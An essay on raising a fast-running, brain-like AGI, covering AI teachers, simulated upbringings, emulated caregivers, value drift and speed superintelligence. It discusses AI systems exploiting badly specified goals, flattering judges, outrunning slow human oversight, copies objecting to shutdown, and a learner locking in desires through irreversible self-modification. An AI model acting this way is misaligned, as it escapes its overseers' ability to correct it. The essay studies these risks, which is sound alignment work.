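AI teachers are most reliable when the right answer is clear. Lin and colleagues tested a large language model on pairs of summaries. People had already recorded which summary they preferred in each pair and how confident they were. The AI agreed with them less often when they had been less confident. A reward model trained on AI judgments had the same weakness. If moral judgments follow this pattern, an AI teacher could tell a learner not to hit people but might be a poor guide to whether it should tell a grieving friend an unwelcome truth. Caregivers could leave the easy cases to the AI and spend their own time on the hard ones, as long as the AI could tell them apart.

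Lin and colleagues got better results by training the reward model first on pairs with an obvious difference and working up to closer ones. They then used each reward model to train a language model with 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. GPT-4o, another language model, compared the trained model's answers with its answers from before training.

| Training method | Preferred for harmlessness | Preferred for helpfulness |
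| --- | --- | --- |
| Constitutional AI | 79% | 85% |
| Later standard method | 83% | 86% |
| Easy pairs first | 92% | 93% |

So both helpfulness and harmlessness can pass from an AI teacher to its pupil, at least in the opinion of a third AI.

A teacher can be less capable than its pupil. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained a model with only 125 million parameters on human judgments of which answers were more helpful and harmless. They then had it judge new pairs of answers and used its choices to train pupils with up to 13 billion parameters, about a hundred times its size. The pupils did about as well as pupils trained on human judgments of the same pairs, and sometimes better. When the teacher's choice differed from a human's, the teacher's was better almost half the time.

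The small model was also sometimes a better teacher than GPT-4, which had instructions but no training on the human judgments. This suggests a stand-in may need examples of what people think more than it needs general intelligence. But other AI models scored these results too. If they missed the same things the teacher missed, the scores wouldn't show it.

These experiments tested how a model answers prompts, not whether it cares about anyone. A brain-like AGI with working social instincts might need less from an AI teacher, because the teaching could rely mostly on the learner's own compassion, as in Hoffman's account of induction. A teacher running at the learner's speed could point out a crying child immediately. It would have to recognise that someone was hurt, but not feel sorry for them.

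### Simulated families and societies

Besides judging behaviour, family members want things, get their feelings hurt and remember broken promises. In the comments on Byrnes's post about social instincts, one reader suggested building a crude "loving family" simulator in which an AGI could grow up at its own speed. Another reader thought the simulated characters might imitate recordings of people playing cooperative online games. Such characters might teach the golden rule, though not everything people value.

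In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell proposes a more detailed plan to raise AIs together in simulated worlds. The simplest could be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones could resemble Minecraft or eventually a full physical world. The young AIs would start out selfish, seeking knowledge and power. To get along, they would have to learn to predict what others want. If their design worked, they would gradually adopt others' wishes as their own goals.

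Cannell would test the AIs by giving them power. In one scenario, the winner of a long struggle must choose whether to give up its own life to bring everyone else back, or to rule the world at their expense. The simulated worlds would have magic instead of technology, so that the AIs wouldn't learn about computers or guess that they were in a simulation.

Panels of people would score the AIs' behavior, and programs would learn to predict those scores so they could judge many more cases. The judges could also read the AIs' thoughts. The AIs would never find out their scores, so they couldn't learn to flatter the judges. This makes people examiners instead of caregivers. If an AI were unkind, only the other characters could react, though Cannell thinks some human-controlled avatars might guide early training. An avatar could hold an ordinary conversation at the near-human speeds he expects,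 but at k = 1,000 it would seem to the AIs to stand still.

Hiding the scores doesn't entirely prevent over-optimisation, because the developers still see them. If they test a thousand designs and keep the one with the highest score, they may pick one that happens to look good to the judges. Gao and colleagues studied a similar selection method, in which a model writes several answers and the proxy picks the best. They found much the same relationship between proxy and gold scores as in reinforcement learning.

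A simulated childhood also wouldn't remove the need for a real one. Cannell mainly wants to use simulations to find out which designs become altruistic. Developers would test designs in simulation, then train the chosen one again with access to real-world knowledge, and that final AI would still need some kind of upbringing. The simulations might help its caregivers plan, since developers could give copies of a design different amounts of company and see how much they needed to turn out kind. If 500 hours proved enough instead of 5,000, live caregivers would cost much less.

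The results would be useful only if the simulated characters resembled people closely enough. *Blog post review*, a largely sympathetic response to Cannell's plan, doubts that developers would have enough computing power for realistic worlds. A small simulated village might reveal many types of psychopathy, but not how an AI would treat outsiders. An AI that grew up where resources were scarce might also be more ambitious in our world than it had seemed in the simulation. A reader of the review objected that the test would mean nothing unless the other characters were intelligent and humanlike, and thought that nobody could make such characters without first uploading human minds.

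Cannell could reply that he wants his AIs to care about whoever is around them, which doesn't require learning exactly what humans value. On this view, an AI that learned to help imaginary villagers should go on to help real people. But real people might be slower than the villagers, who would have lived at the AI's speed. An AI used to friends who answer at once might not recognise a person who takes 17 subjective minutes to nod as the same kind of being.

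Growing up among other AIs might do more for a learner's abilities than for its character. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) argue that AIs could keep learning new things by interacting, because each one changes the world that the others face. An AI alone in a small, unchanging world tends to settle into a routine and stop learning. Other AIs can also provide challenges at the right level. A beginner would never beat a grandmaster, so it would get no reward to learn from, but it can improve by playing opponents as weak as itself.

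The same interactions can teach dishonesty. Long relationships make it worthwhile to return favours, but also to cheat, watch for cheats and avoid detection. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that cooperative animals handle such conflicts by relying on inborn systems for forming bonds, rather than learning how from scratch. In mammals, these systems respond to cues such as touch, voice and eye contact. Byrnes's case for installing social instincts first therefore applies to simulated families too.

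### Emulated people

An emulated caregiver would be a working copy of a particular person's brain, running as software. She would bring her own values with her, so developers wouldn't have to teach them to her. What matters for the learner is how fast it runs compared with her:

effective speedup = learner's k ÷ caregiver's k

If the learner and the stand-in both ran at k = 1,000, they could talk normally. The learner could have company for all of its 20 years, and the whole upbringing would still take only 7.3 days.

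This requires a way to scan a human brain in enough detail to run it, which nobody has. It also requires the copy to run as fast as the learner. If Byrnes is right that imitating neurons takes about 100 times as much computation as running the learner, hardware that ran the learner at k = 1,000 would run an emulated person at only k = 10. The learner would still be 100 times as fast as the emulated person. Developers could slow the learner to match, but then 20 years of experience would take two years.

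Emulation also shifts the mismatch onto the caregiver. At k = 1,000, she would live for 20 years among machines while her family lived through a week. Someone would have to agree to that life in advance, and it might change her. If she became lonely or bitter, she would pass some of that feeling on to the learner.

Developers could limit the change by having many emulated people take turns, or by starting a fresh copy of the same person every subjective month. But they would have to decide what to do with the copies they replaced, who might reasonably object to being switched off. And developers who could emulate people might not need to raise a brain-like AGI, because the emulated people could do much of the work the AGI was meant to do.

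### Where a stand-in gets its values

Byrnes told the reader who proposed a family simulator that he didn't see how it could work. He thought the point of a human family was for real people to give feedback and answer questions according to their actual values. To simulate that, developers would first need an AI with human values, and if they had one, they wouldn't need to raise another. If its values were only approximately right, he expected each generation it taught to drift further from human values.

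In a simple model, each generation of AIs adds an error of size s to the values it learned from the last. At k = 1,000, a new generation could grow up every 7.3 days, which makes 50 generations a year.

| What happens to the errors | Total after 50 generations |
| --- | --- |
| They all point the same way | 50s |
| They point in random directions | about 7s |
| They all point the same way, but people remove a tenth of the total each generation | about 10s |

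In the last row, the total levels off instead of growing forever. If people remove a fraction c of the accumulated error each time, it settles at

s ÷ c

Even fairly weak human checks can therefore keep drift within bounds if they happen in every generation and people can recognise the errors. The model is too simple to predict how much drift would actually occur, since nobody knows how to measure an error in values or whether a large error makes the next one larger.

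There is some reason to expect errors to go in the same direction. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite early evidence that models trained on their own output lose more of the rare cases with each round. If the same happened to values, the learners might still know how to comfort someone who had lost a job long after forgetting how to treat someone in a very unusual situation.

Developers could avoid a chain of generations by training one stand-in directly on human judgments and having every learner study under it. Tao and Li's learners were taught this way, with only one stand-in between them and people. Errors wouldn't accumulate from one learner to the next, but people would still have to update the stand-in as each learner changed.

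The commenter also answered Byrnes with a plan in which people would design the simulated environment and monitor its rewards, without judging each action. They would repeat this over many generations, using AIs from earlier rounds as companions for later ones. This saves a great deal of human time. For example, if a designer makes the characters remember broken promises, that one decision affects every promise the learner makes. The commenter conceded that the plan was very flawed. Byrnes replied that complex environments seemed to him more important for making an AI capable than for giving it good values.

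A designer also has to foresee what the learner might do. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues mention simulated creatures that surprised their makers by exploiting badly specified goals or errors in their worlds. A learner might discover that leaving the room makes characters forget a broken promise, and it could use the trick thousands of times before a designer noticed.

Stand-ins could catch one another's mistakes, but only if they make different ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers with help from 45 scientists. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper only 3.4 per cent of the time, while two AI reviewers did so 20.9 per cent of the time. Three AI reviewers covered 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but made only 46 per cent of the panel's specific criticisms.

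The points raised by a human and an AI overlapped only 5.1 per cent of the time, and about four-fifths of the points that only an AI had raised were correct. An AI therefore adds a useful opinion to a human panel, but a second and third AI probably add less. Three AI teachers might amount to about one and a half independent ones, though nobody has measured this for moral judgments. Caregivers could get more variety by training each teacher on the judgments of a different group of people.

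Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) imagines stopping the human checks altogether. As fiction, it isn't evidence about real AI, but it is a useful thought experiment. Its characters raise digital beings called digients much as people raise children. In one episode, a group of digients runs at high speed with no humans around. They keep up their lessons for a while out of habit, then stop and gradually lose the skills people had taught them, though they don't become cruel.

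Caregivers who checked a fast learner only for misconduct could easily miss a change like that. If the learner stopped telling the truth, someone could eventually catch it in a lie, but if it stopped visiting a sick friend, there would be no misconduct to flag. Its caregivers would need to list the good things it used to do and check that it still did them.

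## What do arguments about speed superintelligence imply for values learned in childhood?

After a period alone at high speed, Chiang's digients lost what people had taught them. Several writers have given reasons to expect something similar from real fast minds, which might spend most of their time with one another and move away from the values of the people who raised them. These arguments give good reason to think that people would become a small part of a fast mind's life, but weaker reason to think that it would stop caring about them.

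### A mind that is only faster

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished a mind that thinks better than people do from one that only thinks faster, which he called a speed superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, a short wiki entry by Pablo, defines it as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster.

In *On the potential of superfast minds*, Milan quotes Bostrom's examples. At k = 10,000, an emulated brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At k = 1,000,000, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. If a friend dropped a teacup, the mind at k = 10,000 could watch it fall for several hours while the friend's body slowly reacted. Bostrom's estimate of several hours is somewhat high, since a cup that takes 0.4 seconds to fall from a table would seem to such a mind to fall for about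 67 minutes.

Bostrom expected a speed superintelligence to prefer digital work and the company of other fast minds to that of people. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on his chapter, also mentions that such a mind might cope with a slow world by being very tiny or by living in a virtual one.

Most of the debate about speed is about power. Chalmers (2016) describes an argument for a "speed explosion" that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work their designers put in, and AIs take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years, but the AIs then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. All the doublings would fit into four years. *Superintelligence 6* reports the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that faster thought can't speed up progress much because slower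 processes soon limit it.

An upbringing could go wrong whether Solomonoff or Kelly is right. Even if a learner at k = 1,000 never designs a chip, it still has to wait hours of its own time for a considered answer from its caregiver. If Kelly is right, it will also spend a lot of time waiting for experiments and deliveries, and other fast minds will be the easiest company to find while it waits.

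### Leaving slow people out

Sandberg gives everyday examples of how faster participants respond when a slow one holds everyone up. Organisations sideline people who are slow to reply, and engineers design machines to send as few requests as possible to their slowest parts. Typical stock market delays fell from about a second at the turn of the century to milliseconds by 2010, and human traders could no longer compete with the software.

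The trading software excluded people even though nobody programmed it to dislike them. A learner might also exclude people without disliking them, by asking a copy of itself about a poem because the copy answers at once. But the learner would lose very little by waiting for its caregiver's opinion of the poem, whereas a trader who waits loses money. The pressure to exclude people should be strongest where the learner competes with other fast minds, which is more likely at work than at home.

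Sandberg names two kinds of gap that speed can create. A cybernetic gap is a difference in speed between a computation and whoever controls it. An ethical gap is a difference in speed between a computation and the human world, which makes it hard for people to set the computation's goals. A caregiver who can't stop a lie in time faces a cybernetic gap. A family faces an ethical gap if a twelve-year-old learner asks whether it may keep secrets from them and they take a week to agree on an answer. At k = 1,000, the learner is 31 by the time the family has decided what it wants the learner to do.

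Slow control can also do harm by overcorrecting. Sandberg compares it to steering a boat, where someone who reacts too late turns too far and the boat sways back and forth. Caregivers who hear that a learner is too blunt might keep rewarding tact for a day or two, which is several years in its time, and find that the learner has become evasive. They might then push it towards frankness for too long.

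He also suggests that a person, an organisation or a piece of software has a "change budget", the amount of change it can absorb without losing its identity. A transformation that would have been acceptable if spread out over time may exceed the budget if it happens suddenly. Faster information processing makes change build up faster, so the change is more likely to exceed the budget.

Whether a fast learner's change counts as gradual depends on whose clock measures it. Between the ages of 20 and 39, a person might change her religion, her politics and her profession, and friends who saw each change would still feel they knew her. A learner at k = 1,000 could go through the same changes during its caregiver's week-long holiday. The learner would remember changing gradually, but the caregiver would return to find a learner they no longer knew. Sandberg doesn't say how large the budget is,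 so we can't use his idea to work out how much the learner could change before it no longer recognised itself either.

### When messages travel slower than ideas change

In 2011, Cannell argued that fast minds would split into separate cultures. He measured message delays in basic steps of the brain, each of which he put at about a millisecond. When messengers needed months to cross a continent, the delay was more than a billion steps. People changed their words and beliefs faster than news of the changes could spread, so dialects grew into languages. Today a message crosses the world in 200 to 300 milliseconds, and Cannell thought cultures had begun to converge again.

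To a mind running a million times faster than a human's, light would seem to travel at 300 metres per second, about as fast as a jetliner, and a distant website would take a subjective day or two to respond. Cannell expected minds this fast to drift apart, even on the same planet, as people did before the telegraph.

His comparison also works for a learner and its caregivers. The number of thinking steps that fit into a delay is

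steps = k × delay ÷ 0.001 seconds

| Who is waiting | Delay | Thinking steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person, for a messenger from across a continent | months | over 1 billion |
| A person, for a message from across the world today | 0.2 to 0.3 seconds | 200 to 300 |
| A learner at k = 1,000, for a ten-second reply | 10 seconds | 10 million |
| A learner at k = 1,000, for a caregiver who is asleep | 8 hours | 29 billion |

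For the learner, exchanging messages with its caregivers during the day takes about as long as it would between two villages a few hours' walk apart. At night, when the caregivers are asleep, it takes longer than it did between two continents in the age of messengers. If Cannell is right about what drives cultures apart, developers could prevent much of the separation between learner and caregivers just by having someone awake at all times.

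One commenter on the essay pointed out that the delay before a message arrives is separate from how much information can get through. A letter from overseas could be long even though it arrived late. Someone who talks at 150 words a minute for an eight-hour shift says 72,000 words. A learner at k = 1,000 lives through 1,000 days in that calendar day, so it hears an average of 72 words in each of its days. Talking around the clock in shifts would raise the figure to 216, still less than two minutes of ordinary speech.

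Most of the other commenters disputed Cannell's further claim that fast civilisations would lose interest in travelling to the stars, but some of their objections apply here too. An AI whose goals involve the outside world can wait as long as it has to. A mind that expects to live a million times longer may not be bothered by thinking a million times faster. One commenter would sleep for a few milliseconds to avoid the boredom of watching a bullet cross a room. Another doubted that minds so unlike ours would experience delays as we do.

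These replies work well for a mind that already wants to stay in touch with people, but a young learner doesn't have that wish yet. The social instincts Byrnes describes might make it want company in general, but other fast minds could satisfy that wish more easily than people could.

### Hanson's society of fast minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson described a society of fast-thinking emulated people, or "ems". He told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that they would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. Their speeds would vary enormously, and in AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, some ems live whole lifetimes while others are starting a single thought.

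Hanson expects ems to cluster into speed classes with different cultures. Faster ems would have higher status, partly because bosses would run faster than their workers and partly because slowness would remind everyone of retirement. Biological humans would live far from the em cities, mostly in comfort, on investment income. The era might last only a year or two by the calendar, but it would seem like several thousand years to a typical em.

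Relationships between ems running at different speeds could survive in Hanson's world. If employers wanted more workers of one sex than the other, he suggests, ems of the less wanted sex might run slowly to save money and speed up now and then to meet their faster partners. This works because an em can change its speed. Since a human caregiver can't, the learner would have to do all the adjusting by slowing down.

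Robin Hanson says little about children in his work on ems, or brain emulations. Ems would have less contact with children than people do now, because one em could go through childhood and training and many copies could then use what it had learned. Young ems would be given varied experiences in the hope that a few would become exceptional workers worth copying. This plan is meant to produce talented workers and doesn't explain how anyone would learn to be kind.

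Copying would matter a great deal for a brain-like AGI, though, because a developer who raised one learner well could copy the adult. The developer would need to provide the 5,000 hours of human company only once, on top of whatever time it had spent on failed attempts.

*Will young ems be created* (2016) addresses a subject that Hanson mostly left out, arguing that ems who grew up as ems would adapt better to their surroundings than people who became ems as adults, and would therefore be more productive. If so, employers would have a reason to prefer minds that felt at home among other fast minds, regardless of how they felt about people. Human governments might respond too late to matter. The post predicts that thousands of subjective years will pass in em societies before most countries change their laws much.

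Hanson's picture is best read as a detailed example of how speed could sort a society, not as a forecast. He calls many of his conclusions weak guesses, and the economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) complained that the reasoning isn't very rigorous even granting that emulations are possible. Most emulations would also start out having already had an ordinary human childhood, whereas a brain-like AGI would have to get its values from an upbringing in which people already thought more slowly than it did.

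### The case for drift

Together, these ideas suggest an argument that a fast learner could lose the values its caregivers taught it:

1. Values change with experience.
2. A fast mind gets more experience in each calendar day than a person does.
3. The faster it runs, the smaller the share of that experience that its caregivers provide.
4. So its values may drift away from theirs before anyone notices.

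Each step is plausible, but each needs a qualification.

Many adults keep the same religion, loyalties and sense of right and wrong for decades, although they have new experiences every day. If a learner settles in the same way, a thousand extra years might change its values very little. Hanson expects something like this, since he thinks em minds would become less flexible with age and eventually have to retire. But human adults may settle partly because their brains age, and developers might not build that aging into a machine.

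How much speed matters depends on how the learner's values change. If they move steadily in one direction, then at k = 1,000 they move 1,000 times as far in a week as they would at human speed. If they wander at random, many of the steps cancel out, so the typical distance grows only with the square root of k and is about 32 times as large. If innate drives keep pulling them back towards the same point, the distance levels off, and extra speed eventually makes no difference. Functioning social instincts might provide that pull, which is another reason to install them before worrying about the schedule.

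A learner might also run out of new information and spend years reconsidering what it already knows without changing its mind. Sandberg thinks that in a world of fast computers, the slow arrival of information will probably limit decisions more than slow thinking does. But people sometimes change their values just by thinking. A woman who would never harm a dog may realise that her reasons also apply to pigs, and give up pork without learning anything new about animals. New material wouldn't run out quickly either. GPT-3's training text, which would take a person about 3,200 years to read, would keep a learner at k = 1,000 busy for more than three calendar years.

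A faster AI learner gets more reading, more thinking and more time in simulated worlds, but not more of what happens among people. A friend's illness, a school year or an election still takes just as long by the calendar. If the learner's values changed mainly through events like these, its values would change no more often than its caregivers' do. It would also have a thousand times as long to think about each event, which might make it wiser about people.

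The learner could speed up its physical life by using a smaller body, since small bodies can move faster. Hanson calculates that the natural body for an em at k = 1,000 would be two millimetres tall. A learner with a body that small could run, climb and build things at its own pace, but it would be hard to include in family activities such as dinner.

Caregivers could still have a large influence on a fast learner, even if their 72 words a day made up almost none of its conversation. People remember a few words from a parent for the rest of their lives, and some couples have stayed devoted through years of rare letters. People also love dogs that can't talk and plant trees they won't live to see fully grown, so a fast mind could remain attached to slow beings.

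Nearly everyone who manages this first learned to love among people who responded at the same speed as they did. The babbling experiments give some reason to fear that a learner kept at k = 1,000 from the start would never form the attachment. Slowing the learner down in infancy, so that people can respond to it promptly, might therefore do more to prevent drift than spreading the same number of hours of company over its whole life.

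Attachment also doesn't guarantee shared values. A woman may love her parents and still leave their church. An adult learner could likewise be fond of its caregivers and come to disagree with them about how much the welfare of slow minds should count.

People might notice a learner's values drifting if they kept comparing it with its earlier self. Comparing it with its siblings would be less useful, because copies that live together could all drift in the same direction. Automatic alarms could also miss the change. Sandberg discusses the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges, which stop the events their designers specified in advance but may let others through. This can give people a false sense of security. Similarly, an alarm set to detect lies wouldn't go off if the learner slowly stopped caring whether people were happy.

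Developers could avoid most drift by giving each copy a short life. In Hanson's world, most ems at any moment are "spurs", copies that last a few hours before they end or retire. If a learner had good values at 20, its developers could save that version and begin every task with a fresh copy, which wouldn't have time to change much. But the copies couldn't keep learning over the years, and that ability is a good part of the appeal of a brain-like AGI. The copies might also object to ending, especially if they had human social instincts.

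The argument is most convincing for a learner that runs at full speed among other fast minds, does digital work, and has no strong instincts to keep its values stable. It is much weaker for a learner that formed close ties to people early and still depends on them for most of what it cares about.

### Does childhood matter for long?

Even at k = 1, a brain-like AGI might outgrow its upbringing, because it would keep learning from the real world after its programmers had finished training it. Byrnes stressed this when he revised his discussion of life experience in January 2026. He argues that, as a first approximation, people who want an AGI to stay aligned after a long time in the world should mostly forget about its childhood.

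Speed gives the later environment much more time to shape the learner. A 20-year childhood is a quarter of an 80-year human life. A learner at k = 1,000 would live through 1,000 subjective years in its first calendar year, of which childhood would be 2 per cent. Byrnes's approximation is crude for people, who often die before they have fully adjusted to a new place, but it could be quite accurate for a learner that has had centuries to adjust.

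If fast minds mostly deal with one another, the learner would also be adjusting to an adult world made up largely of AIs, whereas a grown child who moves to a distant city still lives among people. The habits that work among AIs might have little to do with being good to humans. Developers can't control the real world, as Byrnes points out, but they can decide whether an adult learner's work brings it into regular contact with people. By his reasoning, that decision could matter more than anything its caregivers said to it at age five.

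Byrnes thinks childhood still matters to some extent. Besides the lasting influence of culture, he mentions feral children and children in Romanian orphanages, whose early lives were far more extreme. He warns that an AGI's childhood could be far outside the human range, and a learner left alone at full speed every night might have more in common with those children than with a child who moved abroad.

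His other reason is that an AGI could lock in a childhood desire before outgrowing it, through irreversible actions or changes to its own code. Speed makes this worse mainly by leaving people less time to step in. Suppose a learner needs ten subjective years of adult life to outgrow a bad desire, but works out how to make the desire permanent after two. If both processes run at the learner's speed, the desire becomes permanent first at any value of k. But the time people have to notice and talk the learner out of it falls from two years at k = 1 to 17½ hours at k = 1,000, and they may be asleep for eight of those hours.

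A faster learner may also make some mistaken beliefs permanent before it sees the evidence against them. Imagine that a learner grows up believing that flattery is good for people. It sees them smile right away, but the harm appears only about six months later, after they have made bad decisions because nobody told them the truth. Suppose the learner needs two subjective years to alter itself. At k = 1, it would see the harm a year and a half before it could make the belief permanent. At k = 1,000, those six months last 500 subjective years, so it could have made the belief permanent 498 subjective years before the evidence arrived.

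Speed makes childhood matter less for values the learner can test in its own fast world and more for values it can test only at the pace of human life, which unfortunately are the ones caregivers would care most about getting right.

A learner might also use self-modification to protect what its caregivers taught it. If it valued honesty and foresaw that centuries among fast minds could make it less honest, it might make that value permanent. But this would also preserve any small mistakes in what the caregivers had taught. A learner that had made the rule "never upset anyone" permanent, for instance, could no longer learn when a friend needs to hear bad news.
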